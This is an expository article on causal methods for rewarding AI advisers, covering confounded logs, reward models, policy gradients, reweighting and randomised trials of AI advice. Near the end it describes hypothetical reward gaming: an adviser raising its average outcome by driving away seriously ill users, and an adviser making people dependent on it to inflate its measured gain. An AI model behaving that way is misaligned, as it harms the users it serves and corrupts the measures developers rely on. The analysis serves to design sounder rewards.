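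The estimate is fragile because the weights were so uneven that the 500 patients carried about as much information as 1.9 equally weighted ones. One patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. The researchers also used a second method that relies entirely on a fitted model of outcomes instead of the weights. It favoured the system too, but any bias from unrecorded differences between patients would affect both methods. At another hospital, the estimated advantage was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Pei and colleagues state that their figures are not treatment effects or changes in mortality, and that the system needs prospective testing before doctors use it.

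### Do people's preferences avoid the problem?

Asking people to compare two responses removes one source of confounding. If the same person sees both "wait" and "see a doctor", the severity of their illness can't explain why one response is preferred. But the choice shows which advice the person liked, and someone who dreads hospitals may like "wait" even when they need a doctor.

Confounding can also return when a developer uses the reward model for people other than those whose choices trained it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment, and the person's choice as the outcome. Exchangeability then requires that the people who see one kind of text have the same preferences as those who see another. This condition often fails when users write their own prompts. For example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive replies full of jargon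 and tend to like them. A reward model trained on their choices could give high scores to jargon in replies to patients.

Positivity is even harder to satisfy, because almost every prompt and response is unique. A reward model can generalise to new text only by relying on shared features, such as truthfulness or length, and those features need to vary separately. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with artificial preferences that depended partly on truthfulness but mostly on following instructions. In their source dataset, the two features had a correlation of 0.63. A reward model trained on data with a correlation of 0.6 chose the preferred response in 67.8% of new examples of the same kind. On test data with the correlation reversed, its accuracy fell to 59.7%.

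In another experiment, the researchers used a dataset in which one group of people judged how helpful responses were and another judged how harmless they were. The first group had mostly written ordinary requests, while the second had tried to provoke harmful replies. An expanded version added artificial labels for how each group would have judged the other's conversations. When the training data included none of these labels, three reward models predicted them with just under 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose as the researchers added the labels to the training data, and rose further when they trained the network to remove information about the judge's aim from its summary of the text, much as the JD.com model removed information about discounts.

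These methods require a record of what each judge was trying to assess, and developers seldom keep one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and responses to people at random, or at least asking people to explain their choices.

### Imitating conversations that ended well

A developer who distrusts reward models might train the adviser only on successful conversations. If π₀(a | x) is the historical policy's probability of giving response a to prompt x, then the share of successful conversations with that response is

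P(a | x, success) = π₀(a | x) · P(success | a, x) / P(success | x).

Imitating successful conversations therefore reproduces past practice, but with more of the advice that was associated with success. In the health service's transcripts, 475 of the 825 successful conversations contain "wait". If the transcripts omit severity, an adviser that imitates these conversations will tell 58% of people to wait, however severe their illness, and about 739 in 1,000 will do well. If it imitated all the conversations, including the failures, slightly more people would do well, 750 in 1,000.

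When the transcripts include severity, imitation is safer than the reward model, because every successful conversation about a serious illness contains "see a doctor". But imitation can't improve much on inconsistent advice. If the nurses had told half of the seriously ill people to wait, they would have said "see a doctor" in only 64% of the successful conversations about serious illness, and the adviser would wrongly tell 36% of seriously ill people to wait.

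A related method keeps the failures, labels every example with its result, and trains a model to predict the next action from the situation and the result. A user then asks for a good result, and the model produces the actions that usually came before one. Decision Transformer, a system for games and simulated robots, works this way. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this method can attribute a good result to the actions that preceded it when the result was due to luck.

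They give the example of a gambler with three options, each of which appears equally often in the training data. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The third also has a negative average and never pays exactly 1. Among the examples that earned 1, two thirds chose the safe option and one third chose the gamble that sometimes pays 1. A model that asks for a result of 1 copies these proportions and earns

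2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average, although it could have earned 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the proportions are already correct. A financial adviser trained this way would learn from people who put their savings into a single share and happened to get rich.

Paster and colleagues prove that the method can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no information about how chance events in the environment turned out. Their alternative, ESPER, groups examples by what the player did, ignoring luck as far as possible, and labels each example with its group's average result. They tested both methods on a version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The original method, when asked for a win, succeeded in 57% of games, and ESPER succeeded in 81%. Training on 20 times as much data did not improve the original method.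 However, ESPER has to learn how the environment behaves, and it may fail where that behavior is hard to predict.

### Hidden knowledge in an expert's choices

Success can also depend on something the expert knew but the model doesn't. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without being told where the prize is, learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize. When the model chooses a box itself, it will predict a prize with certainty, but the true chance is one half.

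Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model uses its own choice as evidence about where the prize is. They distinguish it from ordinary confounding in observational data. When nurses in the health service said "see a doctor", it was a sign of serious illness because they had heard the caller. An adviser trained on the transcripts might write "see a doctor" at random and then continue as though the person were seriously ill.

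Asking for a good result causes a similar error. Half of the service's callers had a mild illness, but 58% of those who did well had one. An adviser that asks for a good result will therefore respond as if the caller were more likely to have a mild illness, although the request changes nothing about the caller.

The remedy is to treat the model's own words as interventions, which are evidence about what happens next but not about the hidden facts that came before. Ortega and colleagues show how to train a model this way if an expert who knows the hidden facts can say what they would have done at each step of the model's own attempts. Old transcripts can't supply those corrections, however many there are. The problem is small if the conversation reveals nearly everything the expert knew.

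### When a raw outcome is a sound reward

Now suppose the adviser answers the service's messages itself, and the developer rewards each response with the raw outcome, 1 if the person does well and 0 if not. This training avoids the reward model's mistake because it will push the adviser in the right direction on average, even though the adviser will get high rewards from people with mild illnesses whatever it tells them.

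Let π_θ(a | x) be the probability that an adviser with parameters θ gives response a to prompt x. Let μₐ(x) be the average of Y(a), the outcome with response a, among people who send prompt x. The policy value is

J(θ) = E[Σₐ π_θ(a | X) · μₐ(X)].

Changing θ changes only the probabilities of the responses. Because the gradient ∇π_θ equals π_θ · ∇log π_θ, the gradient of the policy value is

∇J = E[Σₐ π_θ(a | X) · ∇log π_θ(a | X) · μₐ(X)] = E[Y · ∇log π_θ(A | X)].

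The last step replaces the unknown average μₐ(X) with the outcome that followed the response A. This requires exchangeability. The adviser draws its response at random with probabilities that depend only on the prompt, so exchangeability holds even if nobody recorded severity. The developer can multiply each outcome by ∇log π_θ(A | X) and average the products over all conversations to get an unbiased estimate of ∇J, the policy gradient.

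Developers usually subtract a baseline b(X), such as the average outcome for similar prompts. As long as the baseline depends only on the prompt, it doesn't change the expected update, because the probabilities of all the responses always add up to 1:

E[b(X) · ∇log π_θ(A | X)] = E[b(X) · Σₐ ∇π_θ(a | X)] = E[b(X) · ∇1] = 0.

Suppose the adviser can't see severity and says "wait" half the time. Of the people it tells to wait, 67.5% do well, compared with 82.5% of those it tells to see a doctor. If θ is the log-odds of saying "wait", then ∇log π_θ is 0.5 for "wait" and −0.5 for "see a doctor", and the expected update is

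0.5 × 0.675 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.825 × 0.5 = −0.0375.

The negative sign means the adviser will say "wait" less often. Subtracting a baseline of 0.75 leaves the expected update at −0.0375 but reduces the variance of the updates by about three quarters. The developer then needs about 130 conversations, instead of about 530, for the expected update to be twice its standard error. Differences in severity add noise to the reward but don't bias it.

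A baseline that depends on the response can prevent the adviser from learning. If the developer subtracted 0.675 after "wait" and 0.825 after "see a doctor", the expected update would be zero.

While the adviser learns this way, it says "wait" half the time, so about 250 of every 500 seriously ill people receive the wrong advice. About 75 of those 250 do badly when they would otherwise have done well. A responsible service would let the adviser vary its advice only where nurses were unsure what to recommend.

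### What breaks the guarantee

Old logs break it if the people who gave the advice knew something that the prompt leaves out. Applying the same formula to the nurses' conversations gives an expected update of

0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.70 × 0.5 = +0.0625,

which makes the adviser say "wait" more often. Subtracting a baseline doesn't correct this. If the logs come from an earlier version of the adviser and the developer saved its probabilities, reweighting each conversation by the new probability divided by the old one restores the guarantee. But the weights become very uneven as the two versions diverge, especially over a long series of decisions. This is one reason Pei and colleagues did not train their language model directly on survival. The policy gradient would also have had to spread one outcome at the end of a stay over every treatment decision and every token that expressed it.

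Training the adviser only on its own successful responses can stop its improvement too early. The first step is in the right direction, because failures have a reward of 0 and add nothing to the policy gradient. But further training on the same set makes the adviser copy the mix of advice in it. In the example, 55% of the successful responses say "see a doctor", so the adviser would end up recommending a doctor about 55% of the time. With fresh conversations at each step, the policy gradient would keep moving that rate towards 100%.

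The guarantee also depends on counting every case. If people who wait and get worse go to hospital and never report back to the service, every recorded case of waiting will be a success. With the baseline of 0.75, the expected update then changes from −0.0375 to about +0.023, and the adviser learns to say "wait". Without the baseline, missing failures would do no harm because they count as zero anyway, but missing successes would do harm.

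Finally, the derivation assumes that the adviser can't change who sends the messages. If a developer rewards the average outcome among people who keep using the service, curt replies that drive away the seriously ill could raise that average to 95% without making anyone healthier. To prevent this, the service has to follow up with everyone who sent a first message, including the people who left.

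## How can a reward measure what the advice changed?

An adviser that answers its own users can learn from raw outcomes because chance decides which response each person gets. Some existing datasets have the same property. Paid annotators on crowdsourcing platforms usually rate whichever texts the platform assigns them, so their tastes can't influence what they read. Lin and colleagues train language models on such data and contrast it with data from people who choose what to read. Users of hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on their ratings could learn to write more hateful posts.

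### Learning from randomly assigned texts

Let g(a) be the average response if everyone in a population read text a. The aim is to find a language model π whose texts get the best average response:

V(π) = E[g(A)], where A is a text written by π.

Nobody has read the new model's texts yet, so Lin and colleagues reweight people's responses to old texts. If the experiment assigned text a with probability p(a), the responses of n readers give the importance-weighted estimate

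V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(Aᵢ) / p(Aᵢ)] · Yᵢ.

They call training a model to maximise this estimate causal preference optimisation. A doubly robust version adds ĝ, a model that predicts responses from the text:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(Aᵢ) / p(Aᵢ)] · (Yᵢ − ĝ(Aᵢ)) + (1/m) Σ [π(Ãⱼ) / π₀(Ãⱼ)] · ĝ(Ãⱼ).

The last sum estimates the average predicted response to the new model's texts, using m texts Ã from a fixed language model π₀. The sum before it corrects errors in those predictions, much as the DR-learner's pseudo-outcome does. The estimate is unbiased if either p or ĝ is correct. Since the experimenters set p, a developer can fit ĝ to a much larger set of confounded data without biasing the result.

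Suppose a clinic sends a short reminder to a random half of its patients and a detailed one to the rest. After the short reminder 12% book an appointment, and after the detailed one 20% do. A new system would send the detailed reminder 90% of the time, so 19.2% of patients would book. Now suppose ĝ has the two rates the wrong way round, so that its predictions for the new system average 12.8%. Patients who got the detailed reminder booked 8 points more often than predicted, and those who got the short one booked 8 points less often. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the correction is

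0.5 × 1.8 × 8 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 points,

which brings the estimate back to 19.2%. A system trained on ĝ alone would learn to send the short reminder.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with three datasets of real texts. In one, annotators marked Reddit and Gab comments as hate speech or not, and the aim was to write less hateful text. In another, people read short texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests and rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong, and the aim was to raise that rating. The third was the Hong Kong data with every rating negated, so the most persuasive texts seemed the least persuasive.

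They compared both methods with an outcome-only method, which trains on ĝ without correction, as ordinary training on a reward model does. GPT-4 picked the better of two texts for each of 2,000 prompts. On hate speech, the doubly robust method clearly beat the outcome-only method. On the Hong Kong texts, importance weighting did best, perhaps because the ratings were hard to predict and ĝ added noise.

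Lin and colleagues then fitted ĝ to the inverted ratings but kept the real ones for the importance-weighted part. The outcome-only method became significantly worse, while the doubly robust method improved. They don't explain the improvement, but it suggests that ĝ had contributed little useful information even when it was fitted to the real ratings.

This is early evidence. The test used a small model, Llama 2 7B, and training changed only a tiny fraction of its parameters. GPT-4 stood in for readers. When people made the same choices, they agreed with one another at 0.17 and with GPT-4 at 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for a person, but the win rates still measure a judgment on which people barely agree. Reversing every rating is also cruder than real confounding, which would mislead ĝ about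 some texts and not others. The researchers knew p in principle but trained with another language model's estimate of it, so neither condition for an unbiased result strictly held in the inverted test.

### Why whole texts are hard to reweight

Reweighting works in the clinic because there are only two reminders. A language model can write almost anything, and the probability of a long text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a new model makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely than the old one did, the weight on that text is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. The thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes how, in general, the variance of the weights becomes extreme as the probability of any particular action approaches zero.

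Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, reduce the number of choices by learning which instruction to give a fixed language model instead of changing the model. The system logs the instruction, the resulting sentence and whether the user clicked. Different instructions often produce similar sentences, so the method also treats a click on one sentence as evidence about others like it. This lowers the variance and adds a little bias. The paper reports a fivefold increase in performance in an experiment where a language model wrote film descriptions.

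Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, sort past texts into a small number of types and learn which type works best in each situation. The old system then generates drafts until one is of the chosen type. Within each type, the new texts have the same distribution as the old ones, so any real improvement from choosing better types carries over to the texts that users receive. If the old system generates the chosen type 5% of the time, finding one takes 20 drafts on average. On a benchmark of film descriptions, the method raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. The method can't find the best text within a type, and it still assumes exchangeability.

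Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* that double robustness also works for pairs of responses. Their method beat several standard training methods at summarising Reddit posts, but its results in dialogue were more mixed. GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo judged the summaries and dialogue responses, and simulators supplied the rewards for the film descriptions, so none of these tests measured whether a model trained this way changes what happens to real readers. Schweisthal and colleagues leave live experiments to future work.

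### Rewards defined as a difference

Users may do well even when an adviser's recommendations don't help them. In the health service example, 95% of people with mild illnesses did well whether they waited or saw a doctor. A developer can measure what the advice changed by basing the reward on the difference in outcome between the recommended action and a reference action. If the reference action is "wait", the average reward for recommending a doctor is zero when the illness is mild and 30 points when it is serious.

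In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed rewards of this kind for systems with many agents, such as the routers in a data network. If every router's reward is the traffic carried by the whole network, one router's choice hardly affects its own reward. They therefore subtract the total that would have resulted without that choice:

reward for agent i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where G is the total outcome of everyone's actions z, and z₋ᵢ is the same set of actions with agent i's replaced by a fixed null action. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) loosely describes this "Wonderful Life" utility as the change in the total if the agent "had never existed". According to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, the subtraction removes some of the noise that other agents' activity creates. A variant in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect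 Objects* compares the agent's action with its average action instead.

An agent can't raise such a reward by lowering the total, because the subtracted term leaves out the agent's own move. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states this property for all difference rewards. It also holds for an adviser whose reward is Y(A) − Y(a₀), where a₀ is the reference action. Subtracting Y(a₀) doesn't change which response is best, just as a prompt-only baseline doesn't change the expected policy gradient. The subtraction can make the reward less noisy, and a reward of zero then means that the advice didn't change the outcome.

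Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization*, used a difference reward at Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports company whose users pay to enter contests. For each of four groups of contests, the system could make the contests larger, make them smaller or leave them alone. That gives 81 possible catalogues, and the reference is the one with no changes. The reward was a weighted sum of the changes in revenue, short-term activity and a proxy for long-term retention. In a randomised test on six million users, revenue rose by 0.42% compared with the existing system (p = 0.041). The company measured a gain of 0.51% after extending the system to everyone.

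The test compared the whole system with its predecessor, so the difference reward may not have caused the improvement. The same system might have done as well with plain revenue as its reward. A difference reward also measures the effect on whatever outcome the company chose. Here that was mainly how much people paid to enter contests, and the number of daily users didn't change significantly.

### When a developer can run both branches

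Software can be tested with and without help on exactly the same problem. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, train one language model to write out reasoning that a second, unchanging model uses to solve a mathematics or programming problem. They run the solver K times with the reasoning and K times without it. The uplift is the difference in success rates:

u = p̂(with reasoning) − p̂(without reasoning).

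The reward is

0.5 × (whether the solver succeeded) + 0.5 × (quality score) × u,

where the quality score comes from a separate model that grades the reasoning. For a planner and solver built from Qwen2.5-7B, success on programming problems rose from 52.3% with a reward for correct solutions alone to 54.9% with the full reward. On mathematics it rose from 64.7% to 69.2%.

Without the term for solving the problem, the programming score fell to 52.7%. Reasoning that raises the solver's success rate from 10% to 40% has a large uplift, but the solver still fails most of the time. The score also varied with the number of comparisons, K. It was 53.8% for K = 1, 54.9% for K = 3 and 53.2% for K = 5, although chance may explain some of these differences. With a single comparison, if the solver succeeds half the time with or without the reasoning, useless reasoning will appear to turn failure into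 success in a quarter of cases.

Once a person has received advice, nobody can reset them to see what they would have done without it. A simulated person could be reset, but Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, found that language models were poor substitutes for the participants in two field experiments on COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held out for testing. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

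Training the models on a pilot sample of a fifth of the participants brought their predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones, but their estimates of the payment's effects were still no more reliable than a forecast of no effect. Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o, released in 2024, and four open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need real experiments to find out.

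### A recipe for advice to people

For human outcomes, a developer has to compare groups instead of the same person twice. This takes four steps.

1. Ask experts which responses would be acceptable in each situation, and choose among those at random.
2. Record the probability of each choice when the system makes it.
3. Give a random group of people the reference action, such as the usual leaflet, and follow up with everyone.
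4. Fit a baseline that predicts the outcome from the prompt alone, and subtract it from the reward.

It is easier to randomise and log a strategy, such as "suggest calling the lender today" or "suggest drawing up a budget first", than an exact wording. The language model can then write the text, and the weights depend only on the few strategies. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a similar 30-day study, in which researchers randomly assigned each participant every day to one of five systems that produced a motivational message. Daily randomisation gives many comparisons per person, but it suits effects that appear quickly. If a message changes someone's habits for weeks, some of its effect will be attributed to the next day's message. To measure slow effects, a developer should keep each person in one group throughout.

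*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows why the comparison group matters. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model every day for five days, and only some of the models had personal information about the user. Several attitudes towards the AI changed over the week, mostly in similar ways across all groups. Without the non-personalised group, the researchers could have attributed those changes to personalisation. But everyone talked to an AI, so the study can't show what would have changed without one.

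The baseline adjusts for differences between prompts. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some queries are much harder than others whatever instruction the model gets, so an analyst has to account for difficulty before estimating an instruction's effect. Similarly, someone who asks for advice about a late bill is more likely to be solvent in a year than someone who asks about bankruptcy. The baseline may use anything the person wrote before the response but nothing written afterwards, because a later message, such as a grateful reply, may be part of the effect.

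### How many people does this take?

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²,

where p is the usual rate of the outcome and δ is the change to be detected. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level.

| Usual rate | Change to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 14,400 |
| 10% | 2 points | 3,600 |
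| 50% | 1 point | 40,000 |
| 50% | 5 points | 1,600 |

The samples must be large because individual outcomes vary so much compared with the effect. When 10% of people have the outcome, the standard deviation of a single outcome is 30 percentage points, thirty times a one-point effect. Comparing four strategies with a reference action takes five groups, or 72,000 people in total. Measuring how effects differ between users takes even more people, as it did with the student-aid reminders.

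A good baseline somewhat reduces the number of people needed. If it explains a fifth of the variation in outcomes, each group needs 11,520 people instead of 14,400. In the Swedish vaccination data, predictions from models trained on the pilot helped as much as adding up to 15% more participants, or about 250 people. A simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did nearly as well, so the baseline needn't be a large model.

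A small experiment can get the direction of an effect wrong. In the Ghanaian vaccination trial, a large cash incentive raised vaccination by 11.2 points among the participants set aside for testing, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. In the pilot, which had only ten or eleven villages per group, the same incentive seemed to lower vaccination by 6.9 points. An adviser rewarded on the pilot's results would have learned to recommend against the incentive.

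### What did one conversation with an AI change?

The UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of AI advice on people's lives in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to nine groups. Eight groups talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked to it about a hobby or interest.

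Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. But their well-being was no better than the hobby group's, with a difference of −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04) on a combined score from ten questionnaires. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups had scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09.

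A reward based on whether people follow advice would therefore have been high for these conversations, and a reward based on how the followers felt might have been high too. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the gap was at least as large in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues point out that motivated people may both follow advice and feel better.

Both groups spent the same time with the same AI, so comparing them isolates the effect of discussing a personal problem instead of a hobby. It doesn't show how either conversation compares with no conversation or with talking to a friend. The hobby conversations also contained suggestions, about 0.4 per exchange. The comparison would miss any benefit that both kinds of conversation provided equally, although scores in both groups had returned roughly to their starting point by the follow-up. Each participant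 had only one conversation, the problems discussed were mostly fairly mild, and a general well-being score could miss a specific benefit such as a better job application.

The trial did find one difference that could inform a reward. In half of the advice groups, chosen at random, the AI had personal information about the user. People in those groups followed the advice slightly more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%), and their well-being at follow-up was higher by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08).

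About 95% of participants completed the follow-up, which paid £18 an hour. At that rate of pay, a ten-minute follow-up with the 28,800 people needed to detect a one-percentage-point change from 10% would cost about £86,000. A company with millions of users could afford this for a few important questions, but not for every change to its adviser.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial and calls on companies to offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. It says rewards should include delayed outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards goals, but recognises that these are noisy and hard to trace back to one response. People who turn on an optional mode may also already be keener to change their lives than people who don't. To measure the mode's effect, a company would have to randomise among the people who ask for it, perhaps by giving some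 of them access a few months later.

### How effect-based rewards can fail

A system rewarded for the gain it produces could increase its reward by making people less able to manage without it. Suppose 80% of people reach their goals with an adviser and 70% without it, a gain of 10 points. After months of relying on it, those figures might fall to 78% and 50%. The measured gain rises to 28 points, although people do worse both with and without the adviser. This concern is realistic, since Anderson and colleagues cite research in which flattering models made people more dependent on them. The guarantee for difference rewards fails here because the adviser's earlier actions have changed the baseline. This problem can't occur in Han and colleagues' experiment because the solver never changes.

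A permanent comparison group that has never used the adviser would solve this, because its rate would still be 70% and the measured gain would fall from 10 points to 8. Training on the raw outcome and using the comparison group only to measure the effect is also safer, since a lower baseline then doesn't increase the adviser's reward.

Advice can also harm the comparison group directly. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, and a random half get AI help with their applications. If 60 of the helped applicants and 40 of the others find jobs, the help seems to raise the success rate from 8% to 12%, but no more people are working than before. Wolpert and Tumer's rewards avoid this error because they measure the change in the total outcome for everyone, which is zero here. A developer could test for this by offering the help in some towns but not others and comparing total employment.

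Effect-based rewards may also favour people who respond easily over people in greater need. Training often changes an adviser's general style, which affects all users, even though the adviser could in principle learn the best response for each person. Suppose one style adds 6 points for users who are doing well and nothing for those who are struggling, while another adds 1 point for the first group and 4 for the second. If the groups are equally large, the average gains are 3 and 2.5 points, so the first style earns the higher reward despite doing nothing for struggling users. Counting struggling users' gains twice would reverse the choice. The developer has to decide on such weights openly, as a college does when it chooses whom to remind.

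Finally, the winner's curse affects any system that searches through many responses. Suppose it tries 20 responses on 1,000 people each, and none of them changes the usual success rate of 10%. The best performer will still appear to raise that rate by about 1.8 percentage points on average. Dream11's system guards against this by using the estimate for a small group of users only if it is statistically significant, and otherwise using the estimate for a larger group. But with 80 alternatives to the reference catalogue, about four would pass a 5% test in each group even if none had any effect. Testing the winning response again on new people would remove this bias.
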